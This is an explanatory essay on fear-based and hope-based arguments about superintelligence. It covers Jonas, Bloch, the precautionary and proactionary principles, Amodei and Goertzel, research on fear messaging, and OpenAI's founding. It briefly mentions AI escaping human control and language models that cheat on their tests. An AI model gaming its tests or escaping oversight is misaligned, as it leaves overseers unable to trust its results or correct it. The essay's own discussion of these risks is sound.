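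Nobody knows how much harm holding back superintelligence would do. Even with Golden Rice, a single crop with one main purpose, researchers disagree about how much of the delay was due to opponents and how much to problems with the rice itself. Claims about how many people a pause in AI would kill are much less certain, because they depend on when superintelligence would arrive and which diseases it would cure.

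The worst outcome is also much worse for AI. In Germany, the costs of closing reactors exceeded the estimated benefits by so much that even a tenfold error about accidents wouldn't change the result. Cutting the risk of extinction by less than one percentage point would be enough to justify delaying AI by a year. But experts' estimates of that risk differ by tens of percentage points, so the same kind of calculation can't settle the question.

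Most mistakes in these cases could be partly corrected, though too late for the people who had already died. Japan restarted some reactors, and in 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide, with strict controls, for a complication of leprosy. Ozone depletion is a better comparison for people who fear AI, because the damage would have lasted for decades after governments noticed it. Even so, governments could have stopped CFC production at any time, whereas they might not be able to stop a superintelligence that had escaped human control.

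Asilomar comes closest to what many advocates of an AI pause want, a short halt followed by work under safety rules. Like AI, recombinant DNA was a general technique with many possible uses, and scientists restricted particular experiments without giving up the whole field. But few of those scientists worked for companies racing to sell a product, and they had bacteria that couldn't survive outside the laboratory. AI developers don't yet have a reliable way to make a highly capable system harmless if it escapes.

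## How do fear-based and hope-based stances differ?

Two people can agree about what happened with reactors and thalidomide and still disagree about AI because one takes a fear-based stance and the other a hope-based one. The first gives the most weight to the worst outcome of building AI, while the second starts from the good future AI might bring and looks for ways to reach it. "Fear" and "hope" can each mean a feeling, a rule for making decisions under uncertainty, or a way of persuading people, and people arguing about AI often confuse these meanings.

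### Feelings, rules and messages

A driver who always fastens her seat belt follows a cautious rule, but she probably isn't frightened. People who design shocking road safety adverts use fear to persuade, though they may feel calm themselves.

Hopeful people can favour a pause in AI development. In its 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute asked labs to pause the training of larger models, but it also looked forward to "a long AI summer" in which everyone would enjoy the systems that already existed. Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a global ban, also want humanity's descendants to explore the stars. Fear can also be a reason for speed. Aschenbrenner fears that dictators will get superintelligence first, Bostrom gives the example of a heart patient who may die while waiting for an operation, and Joscha Bach thinks humanity is doomed without AI.

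A feeling can also be justified without being useful. *Toward a “strong” normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle* (Ferguson, 2025) gives the example of a scuba diver in trouble, who has good reason to be afraid but will find it harder to surface safely if she panics. Fear of AI could likewise fit the facts and still lead a government to pass a bad law. Whether fear is justified or useful is a separate question from whether frightening messages work, and neither answer determines which rule people should use to decide about AI.

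### Jonas and Bloch

The philosopher Hans Jonas defended starting from fear in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He thought earlier ethics had dealt mostly with people's effects on their neighbours and contemporaries, whereas modern technology could ruin life for everyone who came later. Most of us feel little for strangers who will live in 300 years. Jonas therefore proposed a "heuristics of fear", in which we deliberately imagine the disasters we might cause them and let ourselves be afraid on their behalf.

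Jonas thought fear helps us find out what we value, because we notice and agree about bad things more easily than good ones. Someone who can't define privacy may see why it matters once she imagines the police reading her letters. But Ferguson notes that Jonas called fear only a useful "first word", since what we fear most isn't always what most deserves fear.

When so much is at stake, Jonas also wanted people to give a bad forecast more weight than a good one. A huge technological change can go wrong in many ways and right in only a few. Technology moves in larger steps than evolution, which leaves less room for mistakes, and people find it hard to turn back once they depend on it. Above all, he thought that nobody may gamble with "the existence or essence of man as a whole" (quoted in *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, Claremont Review of Books). If a technology had a 99% chance of making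 everyone's life twice as good and a 1% chance of killing everyone, Jonas would refuse it, even though on average it would nearly double the value of people's lives.

The word "essence" extends Jonas's rule beyond preventing extinction. He thought that if future people had lost their dignity and didn't mind, their lack of protest would be the worst accusation against us. His rule would therefore forbid an AI that kept everyone contented but left them with nothing to decide.

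Jonas made an exception for leaders, who may risk everything to prevent the greatest evil but never to bring about the greatest good, because people can live without the greatest good. This exception wouldn't cover Bostrom's surgery argument, since humanity can continue even though each of its members dies. It might cover Bach's argument if Bach could show that humanity will perish without AI.

Jonas also used fear to persuade. The introduction to his *The Heuristics of Fear* describes him as a "Cassandra in reverse", who hoped people would believe his warnings and so prevent them from coming true. He thought it unfair to mock alarmists when things turned out less badly than they had warned. That's reasonable, but warnings meant to prevent what they predict are hard to check. If governments halt AI and no disaster follows, the warning may have worked or it may have been wrong from the start.

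The German title of Jonas's book, *Das Prinzip Verantwortung*, echoes *Das Prinzip Hoffnung* (*The Principle of Hope*), the main work of the Marxist philosopher Ernst Bloch, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ernst Bloch* credits with renewing interest in utopia. Bloch says that people have to learn hope, and he ranks it above fear because fear is passive. People with what he calls "educated hope" look for real possibilities that nobody has yet brought about, which gives them a reason to work for those possibilities. This differs from general confidence that things will turn out well.

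Jonas thought Bloch's utopia was impossible and undesirable. He argued that giving the whole world the living standards of rich countries would use up fossil fuels and disrupt the climate. Bloch also hoped that machines would take over all drudgery, until people's jobs and hobbies became the same. Jonas replied that people would lose their dignity and would know their work didn't matter, since nothing would go wrong if they did it badly or not at all.

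*Utopismo e Antiutopismo, em Bloch e Jonas* (2020) treats this attack on utopia as the most vulnerable part of Jonas's book. The argument about fuel has weakened as solar power has become cheap. But the argument about work has become more relevant, because a superintelligence could do every job better than a person. Bostrom argued in *Deep Utopia* (2024) that life could still be meaningful in such a world, though Häggström suspects that most readers will find Bostrom's scenarios repellent.

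### Better safe than sorry

Jonas's book is often read as the philosophical basis of the precautionary principle, which has shaped environmental law in many countries. Under the weak version, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments shouldn't use scientific uncertainty as a reason to put off cost-effective protection when damage could be serious or irreversible. The strong version, from a 1998 meeting of environmentalists at Wingspread in Wisconsin, calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and requires the activity's supporters to prove it is safe.

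The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts the weak version of the precautionary principle. In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), he objects that the strong version "forbids all courses of action, including inaction". One of his examples is a stricter limit on arsenic in American drinking water, which would cost over $200 million a year and might save more than 100 lives a year, or as few as six. But regulation that makes people poorer can also make them less healthy, and researchers estimate that it takes between $7 million and $50 million of spending to cause one extra death. The stricter limit might therefore cause between 4 and about 30 deaths a year. Because people could die with or without the stricter limit, the strong version forbids both options.

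Sunstein (2003) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that people still find the principle helpful because they look at only some of the risks. They mind losing something they have more than missing a gain of the same size. They think of nature as kind, notice memorable dangers more than common ones, and forget how unlikely some disasters are. They also overlook the side effects of regulation. Some of these habits might make people worry too much about AI, since a robot uprising is easier to picture than a slight delay to a cancer drug. But Sunstein accepts that short-sightedness and unrealistic optimism can also make people ignore real dangers. They might ignore the risk of human extinction, for example, because nobody has ever seen it happen.

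Sunstein's objection works against anyone who wants to stop AI merely because it might hurt someone, since launching a superintelligence and waiting for one might both kill people. It works less well against a rule that applies only to irreversible catastrophes. A late cure can lead to millions of deaths, but humanity survives it, so the narrower rule can forbid a launch without forbidding delay. Sunstein defended a special principle for catastrophic risks in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*. But even the narrower rule forbids both options if waiting could also end in catastrophe, for example because of an engineered pandemic that AI would have stopped. People then have to compare the probabilities, which the rule was meant to make unnecessary.

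Max More, who had criticised Bill Joy's call for relinquishment in 2000, offered an alternative in *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), which places the burden of proof on those who want to restrict a technology. He argues that decision-makers should count lost benefits as carefully as direct harms, treat natural and technological dangers alike, and deal with proven threats before hypothetical ones. They should consider restrictions only if the possible harm is both severe and reasonably likely, and they should set a trigger for reconsidering. Where a technology has mixed effects, More would rather compensate people and repair the damage than ban it.

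This rule wouldn't always favour building AI. If someone could prove that a launch had a 10% chance of ending in extinction, the danger would be likely and severe enough to justify a restriction, and More also gives irreversible harms priority over temporary ones. It's harder to know what to do without proof, because an unprecedented disaster stays hypothetical until it happens, and extinction can't be undone.

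How much proof people demand may also depend on what they have to gain. *Knowing and acting* (Holbrook and Briggle, 2013) discusses companies that profit from fossil fuels while others bear much of the pollution. The companies want to act soon and fix problems along the way, but people worried about their water would rather wait for more certainty. AI companies and the people they put at risk are in a similar position, except that the people at risk might also benefit from any cures AI helps develop.

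### What do the optimists hope for?

In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, then both at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, arrived at the idea of existential hope by trying to define existential catastrophe. They define an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of the future's expected value, meaning the probability-weighted average of the value of all possible futures. If a dictatorship took over the world and left humanity only a slight chance of ever escaping, the takeover would be a catastrophe under this definition even if people later escaped.

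An escape would then be an "existential eucatastrophe", an event after which the future has much more expected value than before. The origin of life on Earth was probably one. J. R. R. Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe" for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale. Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* calls an existential eucatastrophe the natural inverse of a catastrophe. Existential hope is the chance of such an event, so it is a probability rather than a feeling. According to a comment on *Increasing existential hope as an effective cause*, the term filled a gap because English has no word for the chance of something good.

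Someone who cares about existential hope could support a long pause in developing superintelligence if researchers used the time well. If launching it today has a 90% chance of killing everyone, safety research that cuts the risk to 10% makes the future nine times as valuable on average, even before launch.

The investor Marc Andreessen has a very different kind of hope, based on trust that free markets and new technology will solve most problems, including those that earlier technology created. In his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023, he named the precautionary principle as an enemy. He also wrote that slowing AI down would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, which he called "a form of murder". But if preventing a cure is murder, recklessly launching a machine that kills people must be at least as bad, so his standard also gives developers a strong reason for caution.

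Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began online in 2022 and became widely known the next year. One of its founders, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, posted as Beff Jezos. The founders argued that the laws of thermodynamics favour ever more intelligent civilisations that use ever more energy, and that people should help this along. They claimed no particular loyalty to biological life, so an accelerationist of this kind might welcome machines that replace us, whereas Andreessen promises that technology will make human lives better. Even if the universe did tend towards such civilisations, it wouldn't follow that they are good or that people should help bring them about, just as the spread of a disease doesn't make it good.

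Dario Amodei's optimism is more conditional. In "Machines of Loving Grace" (October 2024), he imagined powerful AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" that could make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. That progress might prevent or treat nearly all infectious diseases, eliminate most cancers and double the human lifespan. He didn't expect intelligence to remove every obstacle, because experiments on living things take time and trials need patients. He also saw no reason to think AI would automatically favour democracy, and thought people would have to work for that.

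He wrote the essay partly to persuade. He argued that fear can motivate people but that they also need hope, and until then he had talked mostly about risks. His essay makes a good case that AI could bring great benefits, but a weaker case for hurrying. Starting the ten years of rapid progress a year later would delay each cure by about a year, however much progress those ten years contained.

In January 2026 he turned to AI's dangers in "The Adolescence of Technology", which covers AI with the wrong goals, misuse, concentration of power, lost jobs and dangers nobody has thought of. He argued that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, wasn't realistic, and that democracies should instead deny dictatorships advanced chips and use the resulting lead to build AI more carefully. By September he was calling on the whole industry to pace itself.

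Häggström praises Amodei for writing openly about the risks but thinks he dismisses the more pessimistic arguments too easily. Amodei replies that people who don't build AI underestimate how often neat theories about it turn out to be wrong. Häggström thinks someone with experience building AI should say which step of the pessimists' argument fails. This seems fair, particularly since AI's unpredictable behaviour is also a reason to distrust neat theories that it will turn out well. Häggström also objects to the heroic ending of Amodei's essay, which expresses faith that humanity will find the strength to prevail and adds, "We have no time to lose." People still haven't agreed to enter such a crisis, even if courage may help them get through it.

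The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has been arguing with Yudkowsky since about 2000, when Yudkowsky visited his company and tried to talk him out of building AGI. In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, Goertzel concedes that nobody can rule out human extinction, but he objects to the step from "might" to "almost certainly will". He says a mind chosen at random from all possible minds probably wouldn't care about people, but developers start from human values and build systems to serve at least some humans.

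Goertzel also thinks intelligence and kindness tend to develop together. Mammals are more intelligent than reptiles and usually more compassionate, and humans can care about a wider range of creatures than other mammals do. This is weak evidence for AI, because mammals evolved to look after their young and AI systems didn't. Humans also use their intelligence to run factory farms. His better evidence is that developers can use training to influence how language models behave, though some models cheat on their tests, which suggests this influence has limits.

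Goertzel and Yudkowsky agree on more than the tone of their dispute suggests. The book warns about superintelligence built with anything like current techniques. Goertzel doesn't think that language models will lead to AGI, and his team is developing a different design that it hopes will reflect on its own behaviour and act morally. He admits that this doesn't guarantee safety. If his design works, the book's argument might not apply to it, but the design wouldn't make the large companies' models safer.

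His own warning also relies on fear. He says the greatest danger is that frightened people will drive AI development underground or hand control of it to a small elite. He wants thousands or even millions of people to develop AGI openly together, and compares this to open-source software, where many users can find and fix mistakes. Open development works when a mistake causes a crash and someone publishes a correction, but it helps less if one careless user can launch a system that nobody can stop.

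### Should a company train a more capable model?

Suppose a company can train a new model this year that would save a million lives a year through better medicine. There is a 1% chance that it escapes human control and kills everyone. If the company waits a year, safety research will cut that chance to 0.5%.

| Rule | Advice | What the company must know | How the rule can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
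| Jonas's priority for the bad forecast | Don't train it | Whether extinction is a real possibility | Some danger may always remain, so the company could wait forever |
| Strong precautionary principle | Neither train it nor wait | Whether either choice might harm someone | No option is left |
| Precaution against catastrophe only | Wait | Whether waiting could also end in catastrophe | If it could, the rule can't choose |
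| Proactionary principle | Train it, unless critics prove that the danger is significant | How likely the disaster is | Proof may come only with the disaster |
| Highest expected value | Wait | The probability and value of each outcome | A small error can reverse the advice |
| Accelerationism | Train it now | Whether people can correct mistakes later | The first serious mistake may be the last |

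The expected-value calculation is easy if the company trusts its numbers. Half a percent of 8.2 billion people is 41 million, so waiting a year saves 41 million lives on average but loses the one million that the model would have saved. Training now would be the better choice only if the model prevented about two thirds of all deaths in its first year. If the year's research would cut the danger only from 1% to 0.99%, however, waiting would save 820,000 lives on average, so a company that counts only people alive today should train now. No safety test can measure a difference that small. If the company also counts future generations, it should wait even for that improvement.

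Jonas's rule avoids this problem because it doesn't require exact probabilities, only a judgment that the danger is real. That makes it useful when nobody trusts the probability estimates. But following it leads to the same decision whether the danger is 1% or 50%, and whether another year of research would remove nearly all of it or none.

The answers change again if a careless rival will train an equally powerful model this year, with a 3% chance of killing everyone, unless the first company trains its own before the rival does. Training now would then replace a 3% danger with a 1% danger, so the expected-value rule recommends it. Jonas's exception might allow it too, since the company would be gambling to prevent a greater evil. An accelerationist would favor training now even without the rival.

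Amodei and Goertzel would ask how to train the model as well as whether to train it. Amodei would want to know whether the company's safeguards work and whether it has enough of a lead to use them. Goertzel would ask who controls the model and what kind of mind its design is likely to produce. Improving on these points could lower the 1% danger without a year's delay, but the company would still have to decide how much danger to accept.

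## Does rhetoric built on fear help or harm?

Many people who think AI calls for caution warn about human extinction, and critics say that such warnings do harm. The warnings could do harm even if they are true. Someone who shouts "fire" in a burning theatre is right about the fire, but people may still die in the crush at the doors.

### Does it distract from present harms?

In 2023, an editorial in *Nature* called talk of AI doomsday "fearmongering" and asked people to discuss actual risks instead. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) asks in response why we shouldn't care about both.

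Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that attention is limited. Governments pass only so many laws a year, researchers have only so much time, and people tend to worry about whatever others are worrying about. Making extinction a global priority leaves less attention for surveillance, disinformation and lost jobs. Rules that reduce one risk can also increase others. A ban on publishing AI models might keep a dangerous system from spreading, but it could also make models harder for outsiders to examine and help a few companies keep a monopoly.

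Richards and his co-authors, like Max More in 2000, compare the fear of extinction to Pascal's wager. They point out that we spend little on deflecting asteroids because a large strike is so unlikely. Toby Ord, however, estimates that AI is a thousand times as likely to cause an existential catastrophe this century as asteroids, volcanoes and similar disasters. Richards and his co-authors think the risk from AI is far lower than that, because AI depends on people to run mines, power plants and chip factories, and they expect us to notice in good time if machines take over all that work. Their complaint that talk of extinction is mostly a distraction therefore depends largely on how likely extinction is. If Ord is right, ignoring the risk would be the bigger mistake.

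*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper by Müller and Spielkamp for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, objects to how the risk of extinction is calculated. If we multiply even a 1% chance of extinction by a nearly infinite number of future people, the result outweighs every present harm, and human rights never become the top priority. The paper adds that the 1% would only be an opinion, since nobody can observe how often superintelligence causes extinction. This is a good objection to calculations about the distant future. But a 1% chance of killing everyone alive today amounts to 82 million expected deaths, so the danger would be serious even if we ignored future generations.

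Müller and Spielkamp also argue that present harms could lead to catastrophe. If governments use AI to violate people's rights, democracies may weaken and then fail to cooperate against later dangers. This is a reason to work on both present harms and later dangers, though Müller and Spielkamp think the two sides can't cooperate as long as one side's method always ranks extinction first.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about extinction make people care less about present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Some people read five headlines with short introductions about AI causing a catastrophe. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or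 about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

These are the effects of the catastrophe headlines, compared with reading nothing:

| What people rated | Scale | First test | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | +0.12 (uncertain) |
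| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (uncertain) | +0.07 (no clear effect) |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (no clear effect) |

Only the fall of 0.42 points supports the critics. It narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the large number of hypotheses they tested. It also disappeared in the third experiment, which was precise enough to make a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) also found that people who fear uncontrollable AI tend to worry more about misinformation, though this is only a correlation.

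The experiments show how people respond to reading a few headlines once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that they can't show the effects on a parliament's timetable or a foundation's budget. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI, worry about these effects. They note that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction to the European Parliament in 2023. They also cite a Californian bill, SB 1047, which would have required safety tests for the most advanced models and made companies liable for catastrophes.

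Neither case is good evidence that lawmakers neglected present harms. The European Union later passed its AI Act, which deals largely with present uses such as facial recognition and software that screens job applicants. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, but within the same few weeks he signed more than a dozen other AI bills, including several about deepfakes.

It is harder to judge whether funding for AI safety takes money away from work on biased algorithms. According to Müller and Spielkamp, the foundation Open Philanthropy has given $336 million to AI safety research. Those grants diverted money only if the foundation would otherwise have spent it on that work. The foundation also funds global health, so the money might have gone to mosquito nets.

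### Whom do the warnings serve?

A company that warns its product might end the world is also telling investors that the product is powerful. Müller and Spielkamp add that extinction is a convenient danger for companies to discuss. If AI stays under control, they keep their profits, and if it doesn't, profits no longer matter. Rules against emotionally manipulative chatbots, by contrast, could cost them money next year. Big Technology's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* takes the milder view that the people who warn of extinction may be sincere but others exploit them.

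*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions several steps in this criticism. Investment in AI and talk of extinction both increased after 2022, but the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both. Companies also talk a lot about immediate harms, because those can damage their brands. The paper accepts that executives who call for self-regulation while opposing actual regulation could distract from present harms.

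Hoes and Gilardi found that catastrophe headlines made people think AI was more capable of doing harm. This gives the advertising theory a little support, but believing AI could kill them doesn't necessarily make people want to buy it.

The theory that warnings about AI serve the companies building it doesn't fit everyone who gives them. Yudkowsky and Soares say that OpenAI and Anthropic shouldn't exist, so their warnings are unlikely to be meant as promotion for those companies. A warning is self-serving when a company says that AI is terribly dangerous and that it should therefore be the one to build it. Even then, the company's motive is a reason to check its claims rather than to assume they are false. Whether safety rules would lock in the market leaders depends on the rules, and the question would arise even if nobody used frightening language.

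### Did the warnings help build AGI?

Landau-Taylor (2025) argues in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* that the people who feared superintelligence inspired others to build it by telling them it was possible and immensely powerful.

His evidence begins with DeepMind, founded in 2010. Its first investor, Peter Thiel, was a donor to Yudkowsky's institute and met one of DeepMind's founders at one of the institute's events. Jaan Tallinn, another important donor to the movement, also invested early. Salon (2024) notes that Tallinn now fears the race to AGI that his money helped start. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference in 2015 and helped found OpenAI months later. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021, citing ideas about alignment, and soon received $500 million from FTX, a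 cryptocurrency company whose head was a major donor to effective altruism. Safety advocates also encouraged talented students to work at these companies.

Landau-Taylor says that when he raised the danger with leading figures in the movement in 2013, they agreed that their campaign might speed up AI but gave him no argument that the benefits would be larger. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. Many people in the field accept part of this criticism. Supporting the leading AGI companies was one of the mistakes that AI safety researchers named most often in the interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024).

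One reply is that companies like these would have appeared anyway. Google had plenty of money for AI research, and a wealthy rival wouldn't have needed Yudkowsky to see the danger of leaving the technology to Google. This is plausible, but the warnings might still have brought the race forward by a few years. If so, they took away some of the time that the people who gave them now want back. On the other hand, many alignment researchers entered the field because of the same warnings, so without the warnings there might have been more time but fewer people working on alignment.

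The accusation is also stronger against some activities than others. Giving a company $30 million or sending it researchers helps it directly, and someone can warn about AI without doing either. Investors probably learned more from the warnings in 2013 than they do now, when everyone knows that AI attracts enormous investment.

Landau-Taylor expects the same mistake to happen again with governments. He thinks that if campaigners convince the United States that AI is supremely powerful, it will develop AI for the military, as it has done with every powerful technology for a century. Biological weapons are a partial counterexample, since the United States gave them up in 1969, but only after spending more than 25 years developing them.

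He also doubts that slowing AI down would help. He thinks American institutions are getting worse, so a government in 2035 would probably handle superintelligence less well than one in 2025. He would rather improve institutions in general. In the LessWrong discussion of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, one reader replied that most people want the time for alignment research, which accumulates even if governments get worse. That answers the objection only if the research makes progress. Another reader thought that even a hundred years might not be enough. Someone else was more hopeful about a century of research because the field is still so small, and estimated that twenty years of spending on AI safety added up to less than one year of spending at CERN, the particle physics laboratory.

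On the EA Forum, a reader of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* agreed with Landau-Taylor that the safety movement had sparked an arms race, but did not accept his conclusion and still wanted to slow AI down. The reader argued that dangerous AI would probably cause smaller disasters first, and that slower development would leave more time to respond to them.

### What happens when the date passes?

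Warnings attract more attention if they come with a date, but the people who issue them can lose credibility if nothing happens by then. Landau-Taylor thinks nobody has a sound method for predicting when superintelligence will arrive, and that expressing a guess as a range of probabilities doesn't make it better founded.

He also notices that a movement's leaders are often more careful about dates than its followers. The apostles said nobody could know when Christ would return, but many early Christians expected it in their lifetimes. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book about the collapse of industrial society, presented its models as illustrations. He says followers took the models literally, and blames this for China's one-child policy and for forced sterilisation in India. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) similarly finds that believing in a technological apocalypse affects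 people much as millenarian religion once did, although millenarians expected the world to become a paradise. Such comparisons help explain how people behave, but as Landau-Taylor says, they don't show whether a particular prediction is true.

A simple example shows how much trust a forecaster should lose when a predicted event doesn't happen. Suppose Anna gives a 50% chance of superintelligence by 2030, Ben gives 5%, and we think they are equally likely to be right. If 2030 passes without superintelligence, Anna had given that outcome a 50% chance and Ben had given it 95%. Our trust in Anna should then fall from 50% to about 34%, and our trust in Ben should rise to about 66%. This lowers Anna's credibility but doesn't refute her, and it isn't evidence about whether superintelligence would be dangerous when it came.

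The public may be less forgiving. Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues called their 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, and people will be able to quote that title in 2028 whatever qualifications came with it. A warning about a particular ability, such as an AI that can do its own developers' research, would hold up better because it isn't tied to a date.

People who say AI is far off also take this risk, though they seldom name a date. Brown and Duguid's doubts about machines with the language skills of a five-year-old didn't discredit all of Bill Joy's sceptics, and one failed date shouldn't discredit everyone who worries about superintelligence.

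### Do frightened people act?

Psychologists have studied frightening messages, mostly about health, since the 1950s. In Kim Witte's 1992 model, which is still influential, people who see a threat as serious then ask whether they can do anything about it. If they think they can, they try to reduce the danger; otherwise they try to reduce their fear, for instance by deciding that the warning is exaggerated.

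In a 1965 Yale experiment, Howard Leventhal and his colleagues gave students pamphlets about tetanus. Some students also got a campus map showing where to get vaccinated and had to plan when they would go. About 28% of them got the injection, compared with 3% of those who only read the pamphlet. More frightening pamphlets made students more eager to get vaccinated but didn't make them more likely to go. Asking students to plan without warning them about tetanus didn't work either.

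In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and her colleagues combined results from 248 samples totalling about 27,000 people. Frightening messages had a modest effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The effect was about twice as large when the message told people they could do something effective, and the researchers found no conditions in which fear backfired.

Superintelligence is a difficult case for this research because individuals can do little to protect themselves from it. A student can easily get a tetanus injection, but the most she can do about extinction is vote, join a campaign or write to a politician, and she may reasonably doubt that it will matter. A warning that everyone will die is therefore likely to work better with a specific request, such as supporting a particular bill. The same research suggests that despair is most likely among people who accept the danger but think nobody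 can stop it.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages about AI, covering six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and chose which would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall, though they came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

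The researchers explain this partly by the theory that people become defensive when reminded of death, but a recent replication project in 21 laboratories failed to find one of that theory's main effects. They also think people underestimate exponential growth, which makes scenarios of rapidly improving AI feel unrealistic. Their most convincing explanation is that people engage more with dangers they can relate to their own lives. The researchers want to mobilise the public, so they aren't neutral about AI, but that gives them no obvious reason to prefer one theme over another.

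However, their method only ranks messages against each other, so the lowest-ranked one might still persuade many people. It also records what people say would move them, which may not be what does. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely saw job loss as a political issue, and many felt it was up to them to retrain. The test didn't compare messages that offered an effective action with messages that didn't, a difference the older research suggests may matter most.

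A longer explanation can change more minds than a slogan. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk on AI. The median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI, if its development went unimpeded, rose from 50% before the talk to 70% after it. People who already knew the subject well changed their minds less. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts who read texts on AI safety hardly changed their views. The Harvard listeners weren't typical, since they had chosen to attend and a 50% estimate is already very high. Neither survey shows whether anyone acted afterwards.

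Critics also fear that such messages will lead to extremism. Richards and his co-authors ask why people who really believe in the danger don't want to bomb data centres. One answer is that bombing wouldn't work, because companies would rebuild the data centres and the public would turn against the campaign. Most people who believe in the danger have reached that conclusion, but campaigners who reach millions have to worry about the few who haven't. If a message drove one reader in a million to violence, a survey of 1,000 people would almost certainly miss the effect. Campaigners therefore can't rely on surveys to show that their language is safe, and it makes sense for them to reject violence explicitly.

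### Truth and effectiveness

An effective message may still be misleading. Trippenbach and colleagues believe that AI could cause human extinction, but they recommend talking about jobs and children because people respond to those subjects. They note that searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported on teenagers who had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. They recommend using such stories "regardless of how common they may be", although they know that vivid cases make people overestimate how often something happens.

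Campaigning on a real harm is not dishonest, but voters may feel deceived if they learn that the campaigners' main reason for wanting regulation is to prevent extinction. The regulation might also fail to reduce that risk. Parents who are worried about chatbots will ask for age limits and better safeguards for teenagers, and a company could accept both while it trained a superintelligence. Public concern about AI helps prevent extinction only if it leads to rules that apply to the most dangerous systems.

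A message can be ineffective and still be true. If nobody responds to a warning about extinction, the reason lies with the audience and perhaps the wording, and the lack of response is not evidence about the chance of extinction. A scientist advising a government should report that chance even if nobody responds, while a campaigner has more freedom to choose which true things to emphasise.

### Does hopeful rhetoric do better?

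People who describe AI's benefits often have a bigger financial interest than people who describe its dangers. Müller and Spielkamp quote Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, saying in 2025 that AI's benefits for the climate alone would far outweigh its energy use. Marc Andreessen, who called slowing AI down a form of murder, invests in AI companies. A financial interest doesn't make warnings or promises false, but anyone who dismisses AI companies' warnings as marketing should be at least as suspicious of the promises.

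Optimists also get dates wrong. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later became one of the best-known people warning about AI, said that medical schools should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at reading scans within five years. Hospitals were still short of radiologists long after those five years had passed. Dario Amodei's prediction of a century's medical progress in a decade is harder to refute, because the decade starts only when powerful AI arrives.

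Hope can distract people too. Those who expect superintelligence to give us fusion power soon may think cutting emissions now is pointless. Müller and Spielkamp complain that extreme optimists and extreme pessimists both treat AGI as inevitable, so the public debates how to cope with it rather than whether to build it. And if warnings about AI's power attracted investors, promises of cures and enormous profits presumably attract more.

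Some evidence from climate research suggests that the prospect of a good future motivates people. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) asked 1,654 people about two futures, one in which society acts on climate change and one in which it doesn't. Their support for climate policy was much more closely related to how attractive they found the first future than to how bad they found the second. The analysis was exploratory, and people who already support climate policy may simply find the future it would bring more appealing. But the good future in the study was one that people had brought about together. That is closer to Bloch's educated hope than to Andreessen's confidence in markets, which gives listeners little to do.

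## How did the argument enter AI companies' founding documents and safety rules?

OpenAI and Anthropic warn about the dangers of AI while promising great benefits from it, so they have had to explain why they build it. They argue that someone will build advanced AI anyway, so it is better for a careful developer to do it. This argument was first a reason to start building and later also became a reason to loosen promises about when to stop.

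### Someone other than Google

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public years later, after Musk sued OpenAI.

Altman, Musk and a group of researchers launched OpenAI as a non-profit that December. Their announcement, which didn't mention Google, took for granted that human-level AI would arrive. OpenAI (2015) argued that the world would then need a leading research institution able to "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest".

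OpenAI's founders also wanted to spread AI widely. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted them as wanting it "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", and a copy of the announcement in Conn (2015), *OpenAI Announced*, has the same wording. The version now on OpenAI's website ends the phrase with "as possible" and omits "safely". The omission matters because AI shared with everyone also reaches careless users, but an edit to an old web page is weak evidence of a change in policy.

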